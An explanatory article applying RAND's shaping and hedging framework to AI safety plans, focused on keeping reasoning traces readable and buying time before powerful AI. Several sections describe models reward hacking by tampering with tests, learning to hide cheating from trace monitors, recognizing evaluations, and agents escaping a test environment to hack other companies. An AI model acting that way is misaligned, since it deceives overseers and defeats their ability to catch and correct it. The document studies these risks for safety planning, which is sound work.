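# Shaping and hedging actions in AI safety strategy

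## What shaping and hedging actions are

Shaping actions and hedging actions are two ways for an organization to prepare for an uncertain future. Every plan relies on premises, which are claims about what that future will be like. A shaping action is a step the organization takes now to influence whether a premise holds. A hedging action is a step it takes now to be better prepared if the premise fails.

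The terms "shaping action" and "hedging action" come from assumption-based planning, a method that researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, developed for the US Army around 1990. The distinction is useful in AI safety because plans in that field rely on assumptions about AI models that nobody has built yet, such as the assumption that people will be able to read the models' reasoning. An organization can work to keep that reasoning readable (shaping) or develop safeguards for models whose reasoning nobody can read (hedging), but the same researchers cannot do both at once. No published AI safety plan appears to use RAND's two labels systematically, so sorting a plan's actions into shaping and hedging requires interpretation.

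### Origins in Army planning

The Army's Training and Doctrine Command ran an exercise called Army 21, which looked up to thirty years ahead to consider how the Army should fight in the twenty-first century. Its planners originally extrapolated important trends, combined them into a "most likely" future world, and planned for that world. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) accept this approach when the most likely world has at least an even chance of arriving. In very uncertain times its chance is much smaller, so the plan prepares for a future that will probably not come. The end of the Cold War made even the Army's short-range planning this uncertain.

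The four RAND researchers, James Dewar, Carl Builder, William Hix and Morlie Levin, start with the assumptions behind an organization's current plan, because the organization can identify those even though nobody can know what the world will look like in thirty years. It can then look for the assumptions that might fail and decide what to do about each. The researchers also reject another common remedy, planning for a single worst-case world that contains every known threat, because when one threat recedes, nobody can tell which precautions are no longer needed. Their own method ties each action to a particular assumption, so when planners learn something new about an assumption, they know which actions to reconsider.

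### The five steps

Planners begin by identifying the assumptions behind a plan. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies what an organization is doing or plans to do. Their definition deliberately doesn't depend on whether the assertion is true, because people will argue over whether a given belief is a judgment or a fact. An assumption is important if "its negation would lead to significant changes" in the organization's operations or plans. They admit that this is an unusual meaning of "important", and Dewar replaced the word with "load-bearing" in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same main title as the RAND report.

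Two premises from Army 21 show how narrow the test is. The Army expected to fight alongside the forces of other nations and had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for it. This premise was not load-bearing, because the Army's operations would go ahead unchanged if it had to fight alone. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would work against future enemies. That premise was load-bearing, because its failure would have jeopardized the whole concept.

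Nobody had written down that second premise, which is typical of premises that cause trouble. The RAND team read the draft doctrine, interviewed the officers who had developed it, and agreed with them on a list of 23 premises. Fifteen were explicit, and the other eight had to be inferred from what the doctrine relied on and what it never discussed. The team later concluded that, among the examples it published, only the implicit premises were arguably load-bearing.

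The second step is to find which premises could break. A premise is vulnerable if "a plausible event in the world would cause it to fail" before the planning horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers. Without a horizon, every premise is vulnerable, since almost anything can change eventually. Planners have to ask what could happen, but the RAND team warns that analysts keep forecasting what will happen instead. To counter this, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a thirty-year sleep and having to guess the Army's new role after asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible. For example, they asked whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman and whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. By matching such questions against the list of premises, the team found four pairs of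 a premise and a development that could break it.

Planners next define signposts. RAND describes a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability" of a premise. The hardest requirement to meet is that the indication be clear. A rival demonstrating technology that defeats precision-guided weapons would be a clear sign. If the United Nations sends troops to a conflict that the United States might once have handled, the sign is weak, and even several such missions in a row may leave it unclear whether the UN is taking over as the world's peacekeeper. Signposts also matter for timing, and RAND offers a separate test that compares the warning an organization can expect with the time an action needs.

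Shaping actions, the fourth step, are actions the organization takes within the current planning cycle that are "intended to control the vulnerability of an important assumption". For the assumption about long-range weapons, the main shaping action was to fund enough research into countermeasures, and into ways of defeating an enemy's countermeasures, to preserve the American lead in precision guidance and stealth.

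An organization usually wants its premises to hold because it has invested in them, so most shaping actions aim to keep a premise true. But RAND's definition covers actions "designed either to avert or to cause the failure of a vulnerable assumption", so shaping can also mean making a premise fail. At an Army workshop, one group explored a future in which the Army no longer played a primary role in keeping the world stable. The participants decided that they preferred that future to the present, and they listed shaping actions that would help bring it about, even though these worked against a premise of the Army's own doctrine.

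The fifth step, hedging, takes the most work. A hedging action also belongs to the current planning cycle, and it should "better prepare an organization for the failure of one of its important assumptions". To find one, planners must treat a plausible failure as certain and plan again. Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend that planners first describe a failed-premise world, an imagined future in which the assumption has failed, in enough detail to make the failure vivid. The planners then work out how the organization would respond in that world and which parts of the response it should start today to keep its options open. The workshop group redesigned the Army for its imagined future as a small combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and an active force to maintain the reserves. The redesign served to identify preparations that could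 not wait, and nobody proposed carrying out the reorganization at once.

This step could easily overwhelm a planning staff, because *M* pairs of a premise and a way for it to fail produce 2^*M* − 1 combinations with at least one failure. Ten pairs produce 1,023 possible worlds. The paper cuts the number to *M* by examining failures one at a time, and it reports from business experience that more than six worlds become unwieldy. It acknowledges that some combinations have joint effects that deserve special study. The shortcut is therefore weakest where one event could break several premises together.

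The last three steps depend on the first two but can be done in any order. An organization may also stop early. Dewar and colleagues describe skipping the fifth step, hedging actions, as quicker and cheaper but riskier. Skipping it is tempting because, as Dewar observes, people usually find shaping actions easier to think of than hedging actions.

### Picnics, cars and oil companies

RAND's simplest illustration of a hedge is a picnic. The host assumes it will not rain and cannot change the weather, so no shaping action is available. The host can still hedge by clearing a space indoors for the table and chairs, deciding who will carry what, and putting the barbecue under the eaves so that the food stays dry. Carrying the table inside is not one of the hedges, because it can wait until the rain starts. These preparations make sense whether or not the host is looking forward to the picnic.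 Shaping, by contrast, requires an opinion about which outcome is better, because the planner must choose which one to make more likely.

A person can't influence the weather but can influence whether a car breaks down. Dewar imagines someone who plans to drive to a restaurant for a romantic dinner. Taking the car to be repaired is shaping, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour in advance whether their car would be available is hedging, and so is joining an automobile club that rescues stranded drivers. All three actions concern the premise that the car will get the couple to dinner, but only the repair affects whether that premise holds.

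Dewar and colleagues take a business example, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, from Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View*. Shell's planners used their own methods, and RAND applied its labels to their work afterwards. One premise they examined was that oil prices would stay high. A collapse would hurt all oil companies about equally and force Shell to sell its petrol for less, unless that petrol was in some way special. So Shell began research on a clean, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a higher price. RAND counts this as shaping because it was meant to hold up the price of Shell's product. The label fits only if the premise is that Shell's own petrol will fetch a good price. If the premise is that oil will stay expensive, the research looks more like a hedge, since it could not affect the price of crude oil.

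Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas from the Troll field, assuming gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. European countries had informally agreed to let the Soviet Union supply no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas markets. If relations improved and they dropped the limit, cheap Soviet gas could bring prices down sharply. Shell had no control over Soviet politics, so it hedged. It made an extra effort to reduce the platform's cost, and it held back from investing too heavily in new oil fields and from buying other oil companies at premium prices, while its competitors did both. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier.

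The story explains the distinction well, but it is poor evidence that hedging is worthwhile, because it concerns a company whose precautions turned out to be right. If prices had stayed high, Shell might have looked too timid compared with the rivals who bought early. RAND doesn't describe any hedges that cost money and were never needed.

### Limits of the method

Dewar and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. It improves an existing plan but does not produce a new one, and Dewar calls it a "post-planning" tool. It also works badly on a plan that avoids hard choices. When the RAND team applied it to an Army list of desirable equipment, drawn up without regard to cost, the premises they found were too general to be of much use. The list covered almost any future because the Army had not yet given anything up. An organization's premises become visible when it chooses one thing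 over another.

Planners who use the method still have to judge which events are plausible and which failures would matter, because it does not predict the future. The result depends on their insight and care. The method leans towards caution because its authors built it for an army, and they doubt that it suits businesses that must take large risks to earn large returns. They also say that a badly handled hedge can weaken a shaping action.

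No one can prove in the short term that the method works. Dewar and his colleagues say that watching one plan over the years would not settle the matter without a rival plan running in parallel for comparison. They propose a softer test, whether planners find the method useful, and by that test they call it a success. This is weak evidence, since planners can value an exercise that changes nothing. Nine years later Dewar could list many more users, including all the main branches of the US military, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company, but he still had no direct way to count the surprises the method had prevented. In one modest example, from late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market turned before the company had done so.

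### Reasoning traces and monitoring

The premise that people will be able to read an AI model's reasoning concerns the text that current models write while they work. A large language model produces text one piece at a time, each piece roughly a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next piece in enormous quantities of writing, most of it by people. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes whatever earned a high score, or reward, more likely. This process has produced "reasoning models", which write out a long stretch of working before they answer or act. That working is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes such models in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as trained to "think out loud".

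*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need the trace for hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a piece of text. A result reached in the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down and then reads it. Any sufficiently long chain of steps therefore has to pass through the trace, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to write their reasoning in language that people understand. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but the paper considers this habit less dependable because those tasks don't require it.

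Reinforcement learning is another reason to read reasoning traces. If the grader scores only the final result, a model gets no extra reward for leaving a bad intention out of its trace. Researchers have found misbehaving models writing plain statements such as "Let's hack" in their traces. Training on reasoning traces, which means letting their content affect the reward, could make such statements less common, because a model may learn to leave out its bad intentions without changing its behaviour.

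A trace monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that reads a trace together with other evidence and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one, or investigate further. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the traces did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the broader term monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

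Even when trace monitoring works, it can miss things. A trace is an incomplete record of what happens inside a model, and a harmful act that takes little thought may leave no sign in it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats trace monitoring as one of several layers of defence.

AI safety plans came to depend on readable reasoning traces because they gave developers a practical way to catch a model's bad intentions before it acted on them, and no other method at the time gave comparable insight into a model's reasoning. Developers who built their safeguards around monitoring these traces therefore also depended on future models continuing to write out their reasoning in a form people could follow.

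Plans differ in how much they depend on this premise. Korbak and colleagues left open when traces would be monitorable enough to serve as a "load-bearing safety measure", applying to a safeguard the term Dewar uses for a premise. OpenAI depends on the premise considerably. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. They add that OpenAI has so far relied partly on traces to achieve monitorability.

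The premise is also vulnerable, in RAND's sense, at more than one point. Davies and Bearman (2026) identify five conditions for trace monitoring in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model must need a trace for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could from actions alone. If models moved to latent reasoning, where they reason internally without writing it out, the first condition would fail, and so would the other four.

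Less severe damage has already appeared. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, better able to control what it wrote in its traces, and less likely to include incriminating information in them. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from the institute's own pre-release tests that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

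## Naming the premise and sorting actions by what they do to it

An organization cannot tell whether an action is shaping or hedging until it has stated which premise the action concerns. The premise "People will be able to read what models think" is too vague. Suppose a monitor follows most of a model's reasoning trace but misses a plot the model worked out internally. Some researchers would say the premise had failed and others that it still held, and the developer could keep relying on it while they argued.

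### Writing a premise that can fail visibly

RAND's steps suggest a template with four parts: a claim, a date, a threshold and a statement of who controls the outcome. The claim must be about the future to fit RAND's definition of an assumption, and the date is the planning horizon. The threshold specifies which result would count as failure, so that observers can recognize a signpost when they reach it. The template includes control because planners can only shape what somebody can influence. Dewar and colleagues ask planners to work out how far the organization controls an assumption before choosing shaping actions.

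A developer might use the template to write:

> Until the end of 2027, the monitor we use today will catch at least 90 percent of the sabotage that we instruct our newest models to attempt in tests. It will catch at least 20 percentage points more when it reads their reasoning traces than when it sees only their actions. We control how we train our own models, but not whether competition pushes the industry towards latent reasoning.

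The figures are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own. The comparison with actions alone is needed because, without it, the premise could appear to hold even if the traces contributed nothing. The last sentence shows where shaping could work. The developer can decide by itself not to train on reasoning traces, but it would need an agreement or a law to affect what its rivals do.

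Even this version has a weakness, because developers can measure only the sabotage they stage. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute warns that frontier models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behaviour. A model could therefore pass the threshold in testing and fall below it in real work. A threshold is also useful only if someone regularly checks it, and the institute adds that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

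An event can also serve as the date. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the institute published in May 2026, examines how current oversight could degrade. Its ratings apply to the period before AI fully automates AI research and development. Taylor explains that "likely" means a problem has a 55 to 75 percent chance of reaching the stated severity in that period. Such a horizon suits a safeguard that has to last until a particular stage of AI development, but the horizon's length in months changes whenever forecasters revise their estimates of when that stage will come.

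Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to work secretly against their developers. Part of the argument assumed that AI systems used inside the company would face oversight at least as strong and effective as the oversight of human employees. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objected that the company had described this oversight only abstractly and had not shown that it met the human standard. They also expected the oversight to weaken, because staff cannot review an ever-growing volume of AI output, come to trust the systems, and may relax permission checks to save time. AI systems might also help write the monitoring software that later oversees them. These changes could happen gradually, and because the safety case set no minimum level of oversight, nobody could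 tell when the premise had failed.

Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* warns military planners against a different mistake, assuming something that the plan is supposed to achieve. Its example is "We will establish sea control no later than D+9", that is, by nine days after an operation starts. This assumption is faulty even though it has a deadline and could fail visibly, and "Our monitors will catch all sabotage by 2027" would have the same fault. The trace premise avoids it by holding the monitor fixed, so a falling score reflects a change in the models. The article also advises planners to keep only the assumptions they need to continue planning, since the list can otherwise grow without end.

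### Two questions about each action

Once the premise is worded, planners can sort each action by asking whether it changes the chance that the premise holds and whether it reduces the harm if the premise fails. Both answers compare the world with the action to the world without it. For the second question, planners assume that the premise fails. The table applies this test to the premise that traces will stay readable.

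| Class | Changes the chance that traces stay readable? | Reduces harm if they don't? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Yes | No | Refusing to train on reasoning traces |
| Hedging | No | Yes | Developing probes, simple tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity |
| Both | Yes | Yes | A rule that confines any model with latent reasoning to a sealed computer system |
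| Neither | No | No | Blocking users' requests for help with biological weapons |

The confinement rule belongs in both classes. It would make latent reasoning less profitable, so fewer developers would use it, and it would limit what latent-reasoning models could do if developers built them anyway.

An action in the "neither" class may still be valuable. Blocking requests for help with weapons serves a different premise. Measuring how readable traces are does not keep them readable or make their loss less harmful, but it provides the signposts a developer uses to decide when to act. A trace monitor also belongs in this class. It can catch a great deal while traces are readable, but it doesn't keep them readable and is of little use once they aren't. A developer that puts all its effort into trace monitoring therefore becomes more dependent on the premise without protecting it.

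The same project can be a hedge under one premise and a shaping action under another. Probes are a hedge if the premise is "traces will stay readable", because they help if that premise fails. If the premise is "overseers will be able to tell when a model is working against them", probes are a shaping action, because they make that broader premise more likely to hold. Shell's clean petrol changed class for the same reason. Under the broader premise, nearly all research on oversight counts as shaping, and the hedges are measures for a world in which overseers cannot tell, such as limits on what a model can access. An organization could make its plan look better hedged by rewording a premise, so it should settle the wording before sorting its actions.

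The question about harm also needs care, because an event that breaks the premise may break the fallback too. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. If a new type of model stopped writing out its reasoning and existing probes did not work on it, those probes would not have been a hedge against that change, even if they had worked well on every earlier model.

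### Three plans sorted

The same test works on whole plans, although the writers of these three might sort some actions differently.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They consider systems that perform at least as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Unusually, they list four background assumptions and what follows from each:

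- They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level, so they don't rely purely on human overseers and plan to use AI to help with oversight.
- They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safeguards that developers can put in place quickly.
- They find it plausible that AI will speed up its own development and leave people little time to react, so they may give AI more of the safety work.
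- They rely on approximate continuity, which means that AI's general capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually.

Only continuity is a premise in RAND's sense. The other three are possibilities that the plan prepares for. Each would invalidate a more optimistic premise: that people can supervise AI unaided, that there is plenty of time, or that progress will stay steady. Most of the responses to these possibilities are therefore hedges.

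Continuity is a load-bearing premise because the team relies on it to find its mistakes by testing successive models and to postpone work on far more capable systems. Shah and colleagues say that if AI leapt in a single step from chatbots to replacing all human economic activity, they would very likely have failed to foresee a major problem. They give the premise a rough horizon, "the next several scales", but do not quantify how large a jump would break it. They measure continuity against the resources put into AI, not calendar time, so very fast progress would not by itself break the premise.

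The plan's defences against misalignment are easier to sort. Misalignment means that an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. The premise is that training will produce an aligned model. Better oversight and training methods make this more likely, so they are shaping actions. Access controls and monitoring are hedges because they limit the damage if training fails. The team designs them as though the AI system were an employee who might be a spy. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, is both a shaping action and a hedge because it can strengthen training methods and monitoring.

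For misuse, the corresponding premise is that dangerous people will not get hold of a model's dangerous capabilities. Restricting access to approved users helps keep that premise true. Using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure is a hedge, since it protects people even if an attacker gets those capabilities.

In January 2025, a safety researcher published a more improvised, personal plan for a world in which AI could replace a top AI researcher by 2027 and companies would accept a delay of no more than three months. The plan has an essential layer and a layer of important but less urgent measures. The essential layer begins with shaping. Developers should preserve readable reasoning, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes uses up to five times as expensive, and they should put less effort into latent reasoning.

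The plan then branches. If traces stay readable and reflect the model's real reasoning, the main defence is detailed monitoring of reasoning and actions. If they don't, the main defence is AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even when a model is trying to defeat them. In this case, those safeguards must also work without readable traces. In each branch, the other approach serves as a backup. Developing this kind of control in advance is hedging, while monitoring traces depends on the premise and so falls into the "neither" class. The essential layer also includes strong security, better tests and a deeper understanding of scheming, which the researcher wanted in both branches.

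Of the three plans, this one is closest to RAND's method because it says what developers should do if the premise fails. Its author also pointed out an inconsistency, since a company that refuses to pause for longer than three months may also refuse to pay extra for readable traces. The shaping action would then fail for the same reason the plan was needed, and the outcome would depend on whether the company had developed control in time.

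The third plan, which Taylor and colleagues recommended after interviewing 25 experts, closely matches RAND's last three steps. They want developers to track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on (signposts) and to design their systems to preserve oversight (shaping). They also want investment in new techniques as fallbacks (hedging). They found more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade and judged that these hedges were not yet mature enough to compensate.

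However, the individual actions don't always match their headings. Taylor places under preservation a proposal to keep logs detailed enough for investigators to reproduce worrying behaviour. This is mostly a hedge, since logs help people respond after something has gone wrong. Taylor's list of fallbacks includes training models to be honest and to write traces that reflect their real reasoning. If it works, this training both preserves the premise, by keeping traces accurate, and hedges against its failure, since an honest model might report misbehaviour that its trace doesn't reveal. The fourth recommendation in Taylor's summary, to use a variety of existing techniques now, combines trace monitoring, which depends on the premise, with probes and action monitoring, which hedge against its failure.

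### The premise that there will be enough time

Most of these plans also assume there will be enough time to carry them out. The premise "There will be enough time for safety work" compares two unknowns, how long AI will take to become dangerous and how long the safety work will take. Under that wording, anything that speeds up safety research is shaping. A narrower version is easier to test: "No company will have an AI system that can replace its best human AI researchers before January 2029." Each company can influence this outcome, but none can guarantee it alone.

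Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies when powerful AI might arrive, show how vulnerable the premise is. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident.

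That confidence lasted less than three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

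The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was probably responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

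The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, and the forecasters, who published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors. But their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and even the latest of these would make the premise false. Someone who doubts that such a system will arrive in 2027 can still accept that it is plausible, which is enough to make the premise vulnerable.

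People in the industry had already begun to work on this premise. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The employees wanted society to have "the option to buy time", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They said that competition put every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. This is shaping in two stages, because the tools would make a slowdown possible, but the date would move only if somebody used them.

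Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The second essay rejected stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

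These elements affect the time premise differently. The speed limit is direct shaping because it would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, wouldn't slow anything down by being there. They matter for pacing because, as Amodei explained in September, they can verify whether a company is keeping its promises. Risk assessments and tests mainly provide information, though they would also cause delay if a government could block a model because of the results.

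Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would try a 14-day version of the waiting period. It had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

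How much time would these actions buy? In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland provides median estimates from the AI Futures Project's modelling, with high uncertainty:

| Action | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
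| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called the same delay very substantial, saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because the delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over its rivals while hardly changing when powerful AI arrives. The premise depends on the arrival time, not on Anthropic's lead.

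Even the longest waiting period in the table falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, and it would recover only a small part of the time the forecasters cut from their timelines between August and November. Lifland believes the world needs many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China, and favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. Domestic rules might supply much of the time if it takes a year or two, but if it takes many years, the shaping actions Amodei proposes are too small to keep the premise true.

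Two of the plans sorted above also hedge against a shortage of time. Shah and colleagues want their approach to be "anytime", meaning that developers could put its safeguards in place quickly if they had to. The January 2025 plan assumes no major breakthroughs in safety research and relies on improved versions of existing tools. It also requires a company to secure its model weights by the time AI can replace a top researcher, because otherwise a thief could use the model without its safeguards.

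Some actions support both approaches. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, chief executive Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Pacing is a shaping action because it delays the capabilities, and it also gives society time to hedge by building defences that would limit the harm if those capabilities arrived early anyway.

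Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some other approaches might offer stronger and more general guarantees but may not be ready soon enough, so they concentrate on safeguards that developers can easily add to current training methods, even if those safeguards are imperfect. This protects the plan if powerful AI arrives early, but makes it depend more on developers continuing to build AI in the current way.

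## Keeping a premise true: protecting readable reasoning

The most direct way for a developer to keep reasoning traces readable is to leave them ungraded. This shaping action gives up a benefit, because grading a trace can make a model behave better, at least for a while. The argument for giving up that benefit depends on how reinforcement learning changes text that affects the reward.

### How grading a trace can spoil it

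Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes automatic tests. It can fix the program, or it can cheat by tampering with the tests. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, both attempts earn the same reward, even if the trace openly describes the cheating. To discourage cheating, the developer adds a monitor that reads the trace and withholds the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat.

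| What the model does | What its trace contains | Reward without the monitor | Reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | Honest working | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats | A plan to cheat | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats | Nothing suspicious | 1 | 1 |

Training responds only to the reward, which is no higher for honest repair than for silent cheating, so open cheating may not give way to the honest repair the developer hopes for. If the program is hard to repair, silent cheating may also be easier to learn. Whenever the model cheats without mentioning it, training makes it more likely to do so again. Over many rounds, the trace comes to depend more on what the monitor will accept and less on what the model is about to do. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, as it would if the model had become honest.

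A model can leave out only reasoning it doesn't need to write down, so grading mostly threatens the reasoning it writes out by habit on easier tasks. On harder tasks, it still has to write its working in the trace, though not necessarily in a form people understand.

Developers can also put pressure on traces unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the trace and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may change the trace too. If human raters see the traces, their preferences can influence later rewards. Penalizing long traces to save money may lead a model to skip steps that a monitor needed.

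### The March 2025 experiment

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested both the value of traces and the effect of grading them. They first watched the company's most advanced model of the time as it trained on programming tasks. The model found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work, and soon used both on nearly every task. One ended the run before all the tests had finished, and the other made the program skip them. Both left recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could later count the cases with a simple search.

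They used this count to compare two monitors, both built on GPT-4o, a weaker model. The monitor that read the traces, actions and outputs caught 95 percent of the cheating, while the one that read only the actions and outputs caught 60 percent. The gap was widest for runs that ended early, at 93 versus 40 percent.

These results are encouraging because a weaker model could oversee a stronger one. But the two cheats were crude and very common, and OpenAI's staff noticed one as soon as the monitor did. The monitor also flagged rarer and more inventive cheats, but the researchers had no reliable count of these. They had found few that the monitor missed, though they had not searched systematically.

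In the second part of the experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks that made cheating easy and withheld the reward if a monitor flagged the trace. The model cheated less than one trained without this penalty, but with enough training it learned to hide its intent while still cheating at a substantial rate.

Baker and colleagues could see this only because they had designed the tasks so that a program could detect the cheating independently. They found that a small amount of pressure did improve the model, and a developer with such a check could stop training at the right moment. Real tasks often lack such a check, so Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as selling a slightly less capable model or spending more to run it, to keep the traces useful.

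Some reasons for grading traces disappear if the developer changes the product. A company that shows customers raw traces will want them to be inoffensive, but it could show summaries written by another model instead and leave the traces ungraded. OpenAI hid the traces of its early reasoning model o1-preview from users. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main purpose was to protect the traces from this kind of pressure, and a secondary purpose was to make the model harder for rivals to copy.

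### Are traces accurate enough to protect?

A trace is worth protecting only if it carries information about what the model is doing, but there is good evidence that traces often leave out what produced an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reviews this evidence. In one experiment, researchers rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models learned the pattern and followed it even when it led to wrong answers, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. In their traces, the models justified their answers and never mentioned the pattern.

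Another experiment included a suggested answer in the question. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 percent of cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. Models also make arithmetic mistakes in their traces and then use the right number a few lines later without comment, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the trace. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a trace as a sufficient explanation of a model's answer without checking it by other means.

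Baker and colleagues reply that a monitor needs much less than a full explanation. They call a trace faithful with respect to a property, such as whether the model tampers with the tests, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. A trace can omit why the model preferred option B and still reveal every attempt at tampering. The trace must also be legible to the monitor, since a monitor that reads only English can't use a trace in French. When a monitor predicts tampering accurately, the trace must have met both conditions for that purpose.

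The hint experiments also used fairly simple questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues say that such tests don't distinguish what a model needs to write from what it tends to write. They expect many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that requires planning and avoiding detection, to need extended reasoning, but they consider this an open question.

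The disagreement is narrower than the critical paper's title suggests, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both that paper and Korbak's. If a trace contains a plan to cheat, a developer has strong grounds to investigate. A trace without one is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, because the model may have done the relevant reasoning internally. The premise that traces show what the model is thinking was therefore doubtful from the start, but experiments directly support the narrower premise that a monitor catches more misbehaviour with traces than without them.

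### What advocates asked for

The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and weigh those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

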